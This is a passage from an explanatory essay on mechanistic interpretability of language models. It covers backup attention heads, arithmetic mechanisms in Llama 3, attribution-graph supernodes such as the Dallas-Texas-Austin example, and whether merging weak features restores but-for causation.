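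Hadad and colleagues also use software that can prove a circuit faithful over a continuous range of inputs, whereas most researchers check only a sample. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, circuits checked on samples had about 13 neurons and took a third of a second each to find, but only 19% of these circuits stayed faithful throughout the range. The proven circuits had about 16 neurons and took ten minutes each to find. The method does not yet scale to large language models.

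A subset-minimal circuit is the same as a minimal sufficient set, and a network can have many of them. In the eleven-component example, all 462 groups of six meet even the strictest of the four grades. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to examine every possible circuit. In a network that computed XOR with two layers of three neurons, many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

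Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in the text, and the researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits, three for each model and condition. The circuits had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found with one kind of token also worked for the others, which suggests that the models handle rare and common tokens similarly. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

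Bayat Makou and colleagues think that greedy pruning has to choose between edges that are each dispensable, and that small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps. They suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit, but it could omit an OR gate entirely if each run kept a different input.

### Recovering the missed members

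*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backups by ablating the main components first. Each remaining head's score is the effect of ablating it after the main components are ablated, minus the effect of ablating it in the intact model. An idle backup scores highly because its effect grows, while an irrelevant head scores about zero because it has no effect in either case. The score captures every interaction between a head and the ablated group without measuring each one separately.

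They tested the method on the indirect-object circuit by ablating the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup head from Wang and colleagues' list outranked a randomly chosen head not on the list 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When they instead ablated other trios of heads, chosen to damage the model by a similar amount, the figure was only 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not just on the amount of damage.

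The experiment also shows how much the backups compensate for the loss of the name movers. Ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their normal activity so that they couldn't respond to the ablation, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

Adding the method's eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups made it more complete. Gong and colleagues compared how strongly the circuit and the full model responded when the name movers were removed, and the added heads reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding eight random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but ablating those heads did more damage to the model's predictions on unrelated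 text. A small gap is therefore not enough to show that a search has found the right heads. The method also requires a researcher to know the main components in advance.

JuntaLearner, introduced in *Slaying the Hydra*, does not need that information. It patches sets of heads, measures the effect, and gradually learns which heads tend to belong to sets with large effects. The sets start large and shrink during training, so the method can first detect effects that appear only when several heads are patched together, and then identify the heads responsible.

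The method can also hold some later heads at their normal activity so that they can't compensate. Halpern's modified definition of causation uses the same idea when it holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With the later heads free to respond, patching the name movers had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When those heads were held fixed, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60.

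The improvement in the final circuits was smaller. Across three models and five tasks, JuntaLearner averaged 0.67 for kill and 0.61 for faithfulness, with small circuits given extra weight in the averages. Patching heads one at a time scored 0.64 and 0.59. JuntaLearner's settings were chosen for each task, and with one setting per model its scores fell to 0.65 and 0.59. Holding all the later heads fixed lowered the scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, despite what it revealed about the name movers. The clearest benefit was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head separately.

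## Addition in Llama 3: many neurons that each add a little

GPT-2's circuit for names has 26 heads, while arithmetic in larger models involves thousands of neurons, most of them with small effects. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, an open language model from Meta, completes prompts such as "226 - 68 =". The model treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce "158" in one step rather than digit by digit.

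### From a prompt to 3,200 neurons

Nikankin and colleagues first patched each attention head and MLP in turn, replacing its activity with its activity on a random other prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how far this shifted the probabilities from the original answer, "158", towards the other prompt's answer, "38". For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts that the model answered correctly.

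Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and twenty for multiplication. Three heads are used in all four operations, and each copies one part of the problem (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer.

This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. The score is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, so it isn't the percentage of prompts answered correctly. An average below 1 means that some other token had a higher logit than the right answer on at least some prompts.

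Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons within each layer by patching them one at a time. For each operation, they then kept only the top 200 neurons (about 1.5%) in each of 16 layers, 3,200 in all, and set the others in those layers to their averages. Faithfulness stayed high. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

### Rules that fit many answers

Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the result leaves a particular remainder, when its digits match a pattern such as a 6 in the tens place, or when the two numbers in the problem are equal. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to supply information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues call each of these rules a heuristic, and the collection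 a "bag of heuristics".

To assign neurons to rules, the researchers compared the prompts that a rule covers with an equal number of prompts on which the neuron was most active or contributed most to the right answer. They assigned the neuron to the rule if the two sets shared at least 60% of their prompts. They assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one rule. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because they drew up the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and each type had many versions, such as ranges with different lengths and starting points.

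A rule that fits thirty answers can't pick out one of them, but several rules together can. As a toy example, suppose that each of four neurons adds 1 to the score of every answer that fits its own rule.

| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Tens digit is 5 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
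| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The right answer, "158", leads by 1, and each rival breaks a different rule, so removing any one neuron produces a tie. If three neurons followed each rule, "158" would lead by 3 and no single neuron would be necessary, but removing all three neurons for any one rule would still produce a tie. A neuron's effect on the lead also depends on the rival. The range neuron increases the lead of "158" over "258" but not over "168".

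In the real model, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero and tested prompts that the heuristic covers. Accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from 95% to about 66%. It fell less on prompts that the heuristic doesn't cover. The toy example suggests a larger drop, so the real rules probably overlap. For instance, neurons that respond to results ending in 8 could act as both the "even" rule and the "remainder 3" rule. Nikankin and colleagues add that some neurons don't respond to all the prompts their rule covers, so removing them has no effect on the prompts they miss.

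Removing neurons for several heuristics at once did far more damage. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model whose developers published snapshots from its training, Nikankin and colleagues removed 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their heuristics fitted the prompt. Accuracy fell almost to zero in every snapshot they tested. Removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less harm. They tested only prompts the model had answered correctly beforehand, which matters because the finished Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right.

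### Headcount and margin

Llama3-8B answers 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications correctly. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for its errors. Too few neurons may have rules that fit the difficult prompts, or enough neurons may have them but raise the right answer's logit too little.

They compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more associated neurons, which counts against the first explanation. To test the second, they multiplied each neuron's activity by how much its output favours the right answer, then added up the results. The total was slightly higher for the prompts the model got right.

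If neurons add different amounts to an answer's logit, the number of neurons that support the answer is a poor predictor of whether the model will choose it. For example, ten neurons that each add 0.1 contribute less in total than four that each add 0.5.

The evidence for the second explanation is weaker than the evidence against the first. The difference was small, and the total includes only support for the right answer. The model can fail on a prompt with strong support for the right answer if a wrong answer has more. Measuring that margin would require adding up each neuron's contribution to the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one the model chose.

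Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, also found that the strength of the neurons' activity matters. They took problems that Llama-3-8B solved as Python code or as word problems but got wrong in plain symbols. They then copied the activity of neurons that were important in all three formats, at most about 50 per layer, from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

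Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of neurons shared across formats, not from the model using different neurons for each format. However, the copied activity came from a successful run that had already produced the right answer, so it may have carried that answer into the failed run. The original fault could lie in earlier layers that gave these neurons the wrong input.

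### Twenty-eight neurons in one layer

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, later described a much smaller mechanism in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers.

Their evidence comes from patching between tasks. They used distributed alignment search, a training procedure, to find the directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, then copied only those directions from one prompt to another. Copying them from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to produce "February", and copying them from the question about August into an addition problem tended to produce "14", or sometimes "114". Across all the month questions, the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, appeared more than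 60% of the time.

The two numbers seem to be combined in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues scored each neuron in that layer from 0 to 1 by how much of its output vector's length lay along the answer directions. With a cutoff of 0.4, chosen by eye, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. The table shows the model's accuracy when they zeroed either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer.

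| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |

The 28 neurons fall into six clusters, whose activity repeats each time the sum increases by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 respectively. Each cluster computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. For 18 + 4, the period-5 cluster has to represent 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. We can picture the five possible remainders as points around a circle. Each neuron in the cluster contributes an arrow in a fixed direction, and its activity determines the arrow's length and whether it is reversed. Together the arrows point towards the right remainder, even if no single neuron's arrow does.

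Removing only the two period-2 neurons shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity. Removing the "even" neuron in the toy example has a similar effect, because "153" then ties with "158".

The 28 neurons don't perform addition on their own. The 86% in the table comes from a test that left every other layer intact. Most of the additional errors came from problems with two large numbers, so the cutoff may have excluded some neurons with long periods. Feucht and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by moving its position on each circle, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

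### How far the two accounts conflict

The counts of 3,200 neurons and 28 differ mostly because the methods differ. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the output and took 200 from each of 16 layers. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons from one of those layers by the direction of their output. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) selected neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activity distinguished between digits, which were about 60% of the MLP neurons in the layers they studied.

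The 28 neurons could also be part of the bag of heuristics. A neuron with a period of 2 responds to even or odd results, which Nikankin and colleagues would label a heuristic. When Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons for addition in this way, the most common labels were digit patterns and remainders, which both repeat at regular intervals. Such labels also fit neurons outside layer 18. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons for the units digit and for odd and even sums in layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and one for the tens digit in layer 28.

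Researchers disagree about whether the neurons carry out a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the model combines unrelated rules and has no cohesive algorithm, while Feucht and colleagues describe a general mechanism for addition. Differences between models don't fully explain the disagreement, because Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models as Nikankin and colleagues, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and argued for one algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they propose that the models represent numbers as positions on several circles and a line, and add them by rotating the circles like the hands of a clock.

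The choice of operation may explain more. Feucht and colleagues tested only addition, and Baeumel and colleagues found that the leading neurons for addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B overlap by less than 20%. The 28 neurons may therefore contribute little to solving "226 - 68 =".

An algorithm can also be spread over many weak neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a small network with 512 neurons to add two numbers, x and y, and give the remainder after division by p = 23. Each neuron learned a wave of one frequency and gave a noisy, biased vote. For an idealised version of this network, they proved that the score of answer j is

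score(j) = (aN/2) × [−1 + (p/2) × 1(j = x + y) + (p/4) × (1(j = 2x) + 1(j = 2y))]

where a is the neurons' common strength, N is the number of neurons per frequency, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true, ignoring multiples of p, and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5, the right answer, 8, has the highest score, and there are false peaks half as high at 6 and 10. The margin over the false peaks is aNp/8. Headcount does matter here, because the neurons are equally strong and each one adds to the margin. But the formula is equally short for fifty neurons or five thousand.

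The false peaks also weaken one of Nikankin and colleagues' arguments, in which they contrast the model's errors with the robustness of a genuine algorithm. A network could implement an algorithm by adding up noisy contributions from many neurons and still make mistakes when the correct answer leads by only a small margin.

### An experiment to decide between them

Baeumel and colleagues tried to change one digit of the model's answer at a time. In one example, while the model was solving 347 + 231 = 578, they copied in the activity of the units-digit neurons from 261 + 512 = 773. This should change only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of additions when they targeted the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of these digit circuits.

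Successful swaps show that the neurons are organised by digit, but the swaps would also succeed if the model used a bag of heuristics. If the rules for the last digit favour answers ending in 3 after a swap, while the other rules still favour answers starting with 57, then 573 gets the highest total score.

A better experiment would test whether a short rule can predict what the neurons do on problems the researchers did not use to find it. If the neurons implement one periodic algorithm, each neuron's period, position in the cycle and strength should be enough to describe it. Researchers could estimate these three numbers with some results withheld, predict the activity of every important neuron from layer 16 onwards on the withheld problems, and run the model with the predictions in place of the real activity. If the model still gave the right answers, with similar margins, the short rule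 could replace the list of heuristics. If it failed unless each neuron had its own list of exceptions, a bag of heuristics would be the better description.

Neuron 12439 would be a hard case for the short rule in a subtraction version of the test. If problems with results from 150 to 180 were withheld, the neuron's activity on the other problems might not show what it does in that range.

Withholding some results is essential because a full record of the neurons' activity would reproduce every answer without explaining any. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) similarly objects that an earlier account of an MLP listed the MLP's behaviour on every input and so did not compress it at all.

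Kantamneni and Tegmark have done part of this experiment. They replaced GPT-J's vector at the final position with one computed from a simple formula for the sum, built from nine basic functions. At some layers, this restored the right answer better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions did. The result supports a compact description of what the layers pass on, but the neurons that produce and use this vector could still follow many separate rules.

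The answer may also differ between parts of the model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model. In Llama, a short rule might describe how layer 18 forms a sum, while later layers use a bag of heuristics to turn that sum into a word.

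## Dallas, Texas, Austin: merging weak features into one variable

Besides replacing a long list of weak contributors with a short rule, we can merge several of them into a single variable. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether it first identifies the state as Texas or has only memorised a link between the two cities.

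### From neurons to a graph

Single neurons are awkward units for this purpose because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. They call its units features. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features, so only a few features are active at a time, and these often respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 22%. For each prompt, the researchers make up the difference with correction terms called error nodes, which they can't interpret.

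They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. The researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear:

effect of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of feature s, and wₛₜ is the weight connecting it to feature t. Each feature adds up the effects of earlier nodes and becomes active if the total passes a threshold.

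Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They ignore the sign of each effect and rescale the effects on each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled effects along it, and a node's influence is the combined strength of all its paths to the output. They keep the most influential nodes, usually enough to account for 80% of the total influence, which removes about nine nodes in ten.

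The table gives results for a prompt where the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with more weight on influential nodes.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The 27 most influential nodes account for more than half of the inputs, and the next 209 add 0.29. Pruning therefore mostly discards nodes that contribute little individually but a good deal together.

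### The Texas group

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merge those with similar roles into supernodes. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features promote the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one.

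Lindsey and colleagues simplified the Dallas graph in the same way. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The researchers also found some shortcut reasoning that skips the "Texas" step.

The researchers fixed the groups before testing them. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the features that promote capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers then inhibited the "Texas" group in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

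This is good evidence that the group controls which state's capital the model names. It is weaker evidence that the "Texas" group is a but-for cause of "Austin", because the researchers inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activity. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change an answer. They suspect their interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the graph has the features' roles right. In the election, using negative values is like making Mr. B's supporters vote for Mr. G, which could change the result even if keeping them at home would not. The Dallas prompt is also one of the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

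### Eleven votes as one number

Merging can restore but-for causation because it changes which alternatives we consider. In the 11–0 election, no single vote made a difference. But if N is the number of votes for Mr. B, then N = 11 is a but-for cause of his victory, because he would have lost if N had been 5. The election is the same, but the single variable N replaces 462 sets of six votes, each of which would have reversed the result if switched.

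Not every merge is legitimate. Geiger and colleagues give a condition in their theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model accurately describes a more detailed one. Researchers assign a cluster of the network's variables to each variable in the simple model, with a rule for converting the cluster's state into a value. The simple model is exact if

τ(network after intervention i) = simple model after intervention ω(i)

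where τ summarises the network's state and ω translates the intervention. We must get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then summarise, or summarise first and then intervene on the simple model. If two states of a cluster merge into one value, they must therefore have the same effect on everything else in the simple model. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. Merging the two values of X breaks the model, because the merged value doesn't determine whether Y is 2 or 3.

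The eleven components behind "Rome" pass this test. They have 2,048 on/off states, which we can merge into twelve values of N, the number of components that are on. The margin is always N − 5.5. For example, seven components can be on in 330 ways, and each gives a margin of 1.5.

A merge can fail when its members push in opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in the Dallas graph that makes the model less likely to output "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word. As a toy example, suppose a group has six features that each add 1 to the margin for "Austin" and two that each subtract 1, with a fixed bias of −1. When four of the eight are active, the margin is 3 if none of the four subtracts, 1 if one does, and −1 if two do.

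| Supporters active | Opponents active | Total active | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | Austin |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Austin |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 | Rival |

Having four features active has no single effect, so the number of active features is not a legitimate variable here. The number of supporting features minus the number of opposing features would work for this margin, but it would fail if the opposing features also affected another part of the model that the supporting features did not affect.

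In an attribution graph, one total is enough when each weight is a product of two factors, wₛₜ = gₛ × hₜ, where gₛ depends only on the group member s and hₜ only on the later feature t. The group's direct effect on t is then hₜ × Σgₛaₛ, so the total Σgₛaₛ determines the group's direct effect on every later feature. The members can differ in strength, but they must divide their influence among later features in the same proportions.

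Ameisen and colleagues generally require only that the members' effects have the same sign, which is a weaker condition. Their experiments also usually change a whole group at once, so they don't show whether the members are interchangeable. A more direct test would inhibit different subsets of the "Texas" features by the same total amount and check whether the answer's score fell by the same amount each time.

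### How coarse should a cause be?

Some philosophers require a cause to be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what made the difference and leave out the rest. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make the pigeon peck, but crimson would have worked too, so "red" describes the cause better than "scarlet". "Coloured" would be too broad, since the pigeon ignores blue triangles.

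James Woodward restates proportionality in terms of interventions. A good causal variable distinguishes between states that lead to different effects and ignores differences that don't change the effect. Yablo treats proportionality as a condition on being a cause, whereas Woodward thinks it makes some true causal claims more useful than others, which allows each vote to be a cause as well.

By this standard, a list of eleven voters is too specific to be the cause of Mr. B's victory, "someone voted for him" is too broad, and "at least six people voted for him" is about right. This last description also removes an ambiguity in the but-for test. If N had not been 11, it might have been 10, and Mr. B would still have won, but with fewer than six votes he would have lost. Explaining the size of his majority would require the exact value of N. In a network, a variable with two values is enough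 to explain which word wins, but a researcher who measures the logit difference needs all twelve values.

A perfectly proportional cause can come close to restating its effect. For example, "Most people voted for Mr. B" adds little to "Mr. B won". The "Texas" group of features is more informative because researchers can identify it without looking at the answer, and because its effect depends on what else is in the prompt.

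### Families of near-duplicates

Some of the redundancy in attribution graphs may come from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and those in larger transcoders were more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting.

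Splitting a feature can change what we conclude about causes even when the network stays the same. Suppose a small transcoder has one feature that adds 11 to a margin, against a bias of −5.5. Removing that feature changes the answer, so its degree of responsibility is 1. If a larger transcoder divides the same contribution equally among eleven active near-duplicates, each has a degree of 1/6. Merging them into one variable restores the degree of 1. Attention heads and neurons are parts of the model itself, so feature splitting doesn't explain cases where they are individually weak.

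Near-duplicates also make a group hard to reuse on other prompts, where different members may be active. A related problem is feature absorption, in which specific features take over cases that a general feature should cover. This can produce a feature for "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". A group that worked for Dallas might then miss New York.

### Automated grouping

Annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. Three later projects have made more progress.

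*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, the researchers measure how much each input token contributes to its activity and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. Two neurons count as similar only if they match on both measures, which helps to separate neurons that promote an output from those that suppress it. When the researchers divided the neurons for questions about state capitals into 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within groups had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

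These groups are not sharply separated. The silhouette score, which measures separation on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.07 for 16 groups and 0.19 for 64. Arora and colleagues had to choose the number of groups themselves. They also had language models describe eight groups and tested how well the descriptions predicted the groups' behaviour. For effects on the output, the average correlation was 0.81 for the models' descriptions and 0.65 for human descriptions. For inputs, the model and human descriptions did about equally well.

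Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. They have GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups, which costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph. To test a group, they gave a language model the group's description and asked it to pick the one member out of ten features. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups roughly the same size as the human-made ones, 67% for human-made groups and 22% for random ones. This test probably favours the automatic groups, because they were formed from the same kind of description. When the language model had to recognise text that activates a group, the automatic and human-made groups both scored about 82%.

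Patel and colleagues also tested their method on 100 two-step questions about capitals, using Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. It found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97. Setting that group's activity to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised the probability. However, the method ignores the connections between features, and on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

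Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran the largest test of whether groups of features act as causes, in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They tested each feature on several related prompts and grouped features that respond to, or promote, the same word. In Gemma-2-2B's graph for the Dallas question, they placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups. They then tried to change the model's answer from each state's capital to every other state's by suppressing the groups for the original state and amplifying those for the new one.

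| Features changed | Successful swaps out of 2,450 |
|---|---|
| The groups | 72.8% |
| The most influential features, matched for total influence | 4.2% |
| Random features, with the same number in each layer | 0.7% |

So the effect depends on which features are in the groups, not just on their number or influence. When the target was Austin, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states and the human-made groups for 38. The method did well on questions about book authors (77.8%) but less well on those about company founders (41.7%) and painters (18.9%).

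Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups worked, and they searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. One combination changes only the capital group, which promotes the answer more directly. The 72.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the state group alone controls the answer.

### Is grouping too easy?

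A variable that groups together the entire state of a layer will always pass the test for causal abstraction, because that state determines whatever happens afterwards. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, show how uninformative passing the test can be. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, then tested several simple models of how it does so. For each model, they patched the activity that represents a variable and checked whether the network's answer changed as the model predicted.

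A simple model with one variable for the whole sum was perfectly accurate at every layer, including early layers where the network had not yet added anything. The more specific hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third was only partly accurate in the middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that researchers must balance accuracy against how much a hypothesis explains. Similarly, "The voters elected Mr. B" is a safe claim because it is true under any voting rule.

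Flexible mappings raise a deeper problem, because they can make any algorithm for a task match any network that solves it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the case where researchers can use any reversible mapping between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information about the input, which the mapping can then rearrange into whatever variables the algorithm needs.

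Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They perfectly matched language models with random weights, which cannot identify indirect objects, to an algorithm for that task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after the model had finished training.

Researchers could respond by testing the mapping on interventions they did not use to find it, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that a mapping will work on new inputs. But held-out examples of the same kind are not enough. Sutter and colleagues found that mappings for random networks also succeeded on such examples. A harder test would use new sentence structures or change only part of a group.

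Another reply is to limit the mapping. A supernode is a fixed list of features that researchers turn up or down together, which leaves much less freedom than an arbitrary mapping. Ameisen and colleagues restore some of that freedom by trying several ranges of layers and using the one with the largest effect. Sutter and colleagues add that there is no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be, and that allowing only linear mappings could miss information that networks store nonlinearly.

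The best way to rule out a catch-all group is to show that the swap changes only the state. Copying the model's entire state from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt would also produce "Sacramento", so that answer alone doesn't show that "Texas" is a separate variable. If we instead ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, replacing only "Texas" with "California" should give "Los Angeles", while copying everything from the Oakland prompt would still give "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues found similar evidence of specificity when they inhibited "Dallas" features, which barely affected the features that promote capitals.

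Passing such tests still wouldn't identify a single correct description. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that an algorithm can match a network without being the one the network implements, and that several algorithms can match the same network.

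## Fewer causes through better units or sparser training

If merging features can reduce the number of causes, some outputs may seem to have many weak causes only because researchers have divided the network into unhelpful parts. They have tested this by looking for better parts in ordinary networks and by training new networks in which each part has few connections.

### One layer, two sets of axes

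*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives Llama 3.1 8B openings such as "The athlete that the managers like" and measures the logit difference between "does" and "do". It ranks the model's units by estimated effect, then tests how well the highest-ranked ones work alone and how much removing them hurts performance.

An MLP layer computes the activities of its neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the vector that it adds to the residual stream. Researchers can run these tests on either the neurons or the entries of that output vector. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the vector's entries. With an improved ranking method, about 200 neurons came close to the full model's logit difference, and removing them did almost as much damage as removing every MLP neuron.

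The choice of axes can matter, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose two neurons have activities (1, 0), and the matrix rotates this vector by 45 degrees, giving an output of (0.71, 0.71). Later layers read the output along that diagonal, so the layer adds 0.71² + 0.71² = 1 to the margin for the right word. A fixed bias subtracts 0.4, leaving a margin of 0.6.

| Units | Contributions to the margin | Margin after removing the largest | Degree of responsibility |
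|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1 and 0 | −0.4 | 1 for the active neuron |
| Output entries | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 1/2 each |

The active neuron is a but-for cause of the answer, but neither output entry is. If 1,000 output entries shared the contribution equally, you would have to remove just over 600 of them to change the answer.

A rotation can concentrate a contribution as easily as it can spread one out. For any single prompt, we could choose an axis that accounts for the whole margin, so finding few causes doesn't by itself justify a choice of axes. The neuron axes are easier to justify because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees first, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again.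 Changing the neurons' axes would therefore change what the network computes. No such function acts on the entries of the output vector. The researchers suggest that this is why neurons give smaller circuits.

The ranking method also affected the count. The researchers first ranked units with integrated gradients, which averages a unit's gradient over several steps between two inputs. With this ranking, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's activity as a few active features. The gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as linear on the current input. They tested the circuits from both rankings on the unmodified model, so some of the apparent diffuseness came from a poor ranking.

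They also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons in place of transcoder features. Their method traced 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals, and rescaling any group except "state" could change the top answer. For most of 50 such questions, setting a single neuron's activity somewhere between zero and twice its normal level was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

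The match with Claude is less surprising than it sounds because the manual selection left out 234 of the traced neurons. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Parts of weights that span several heads

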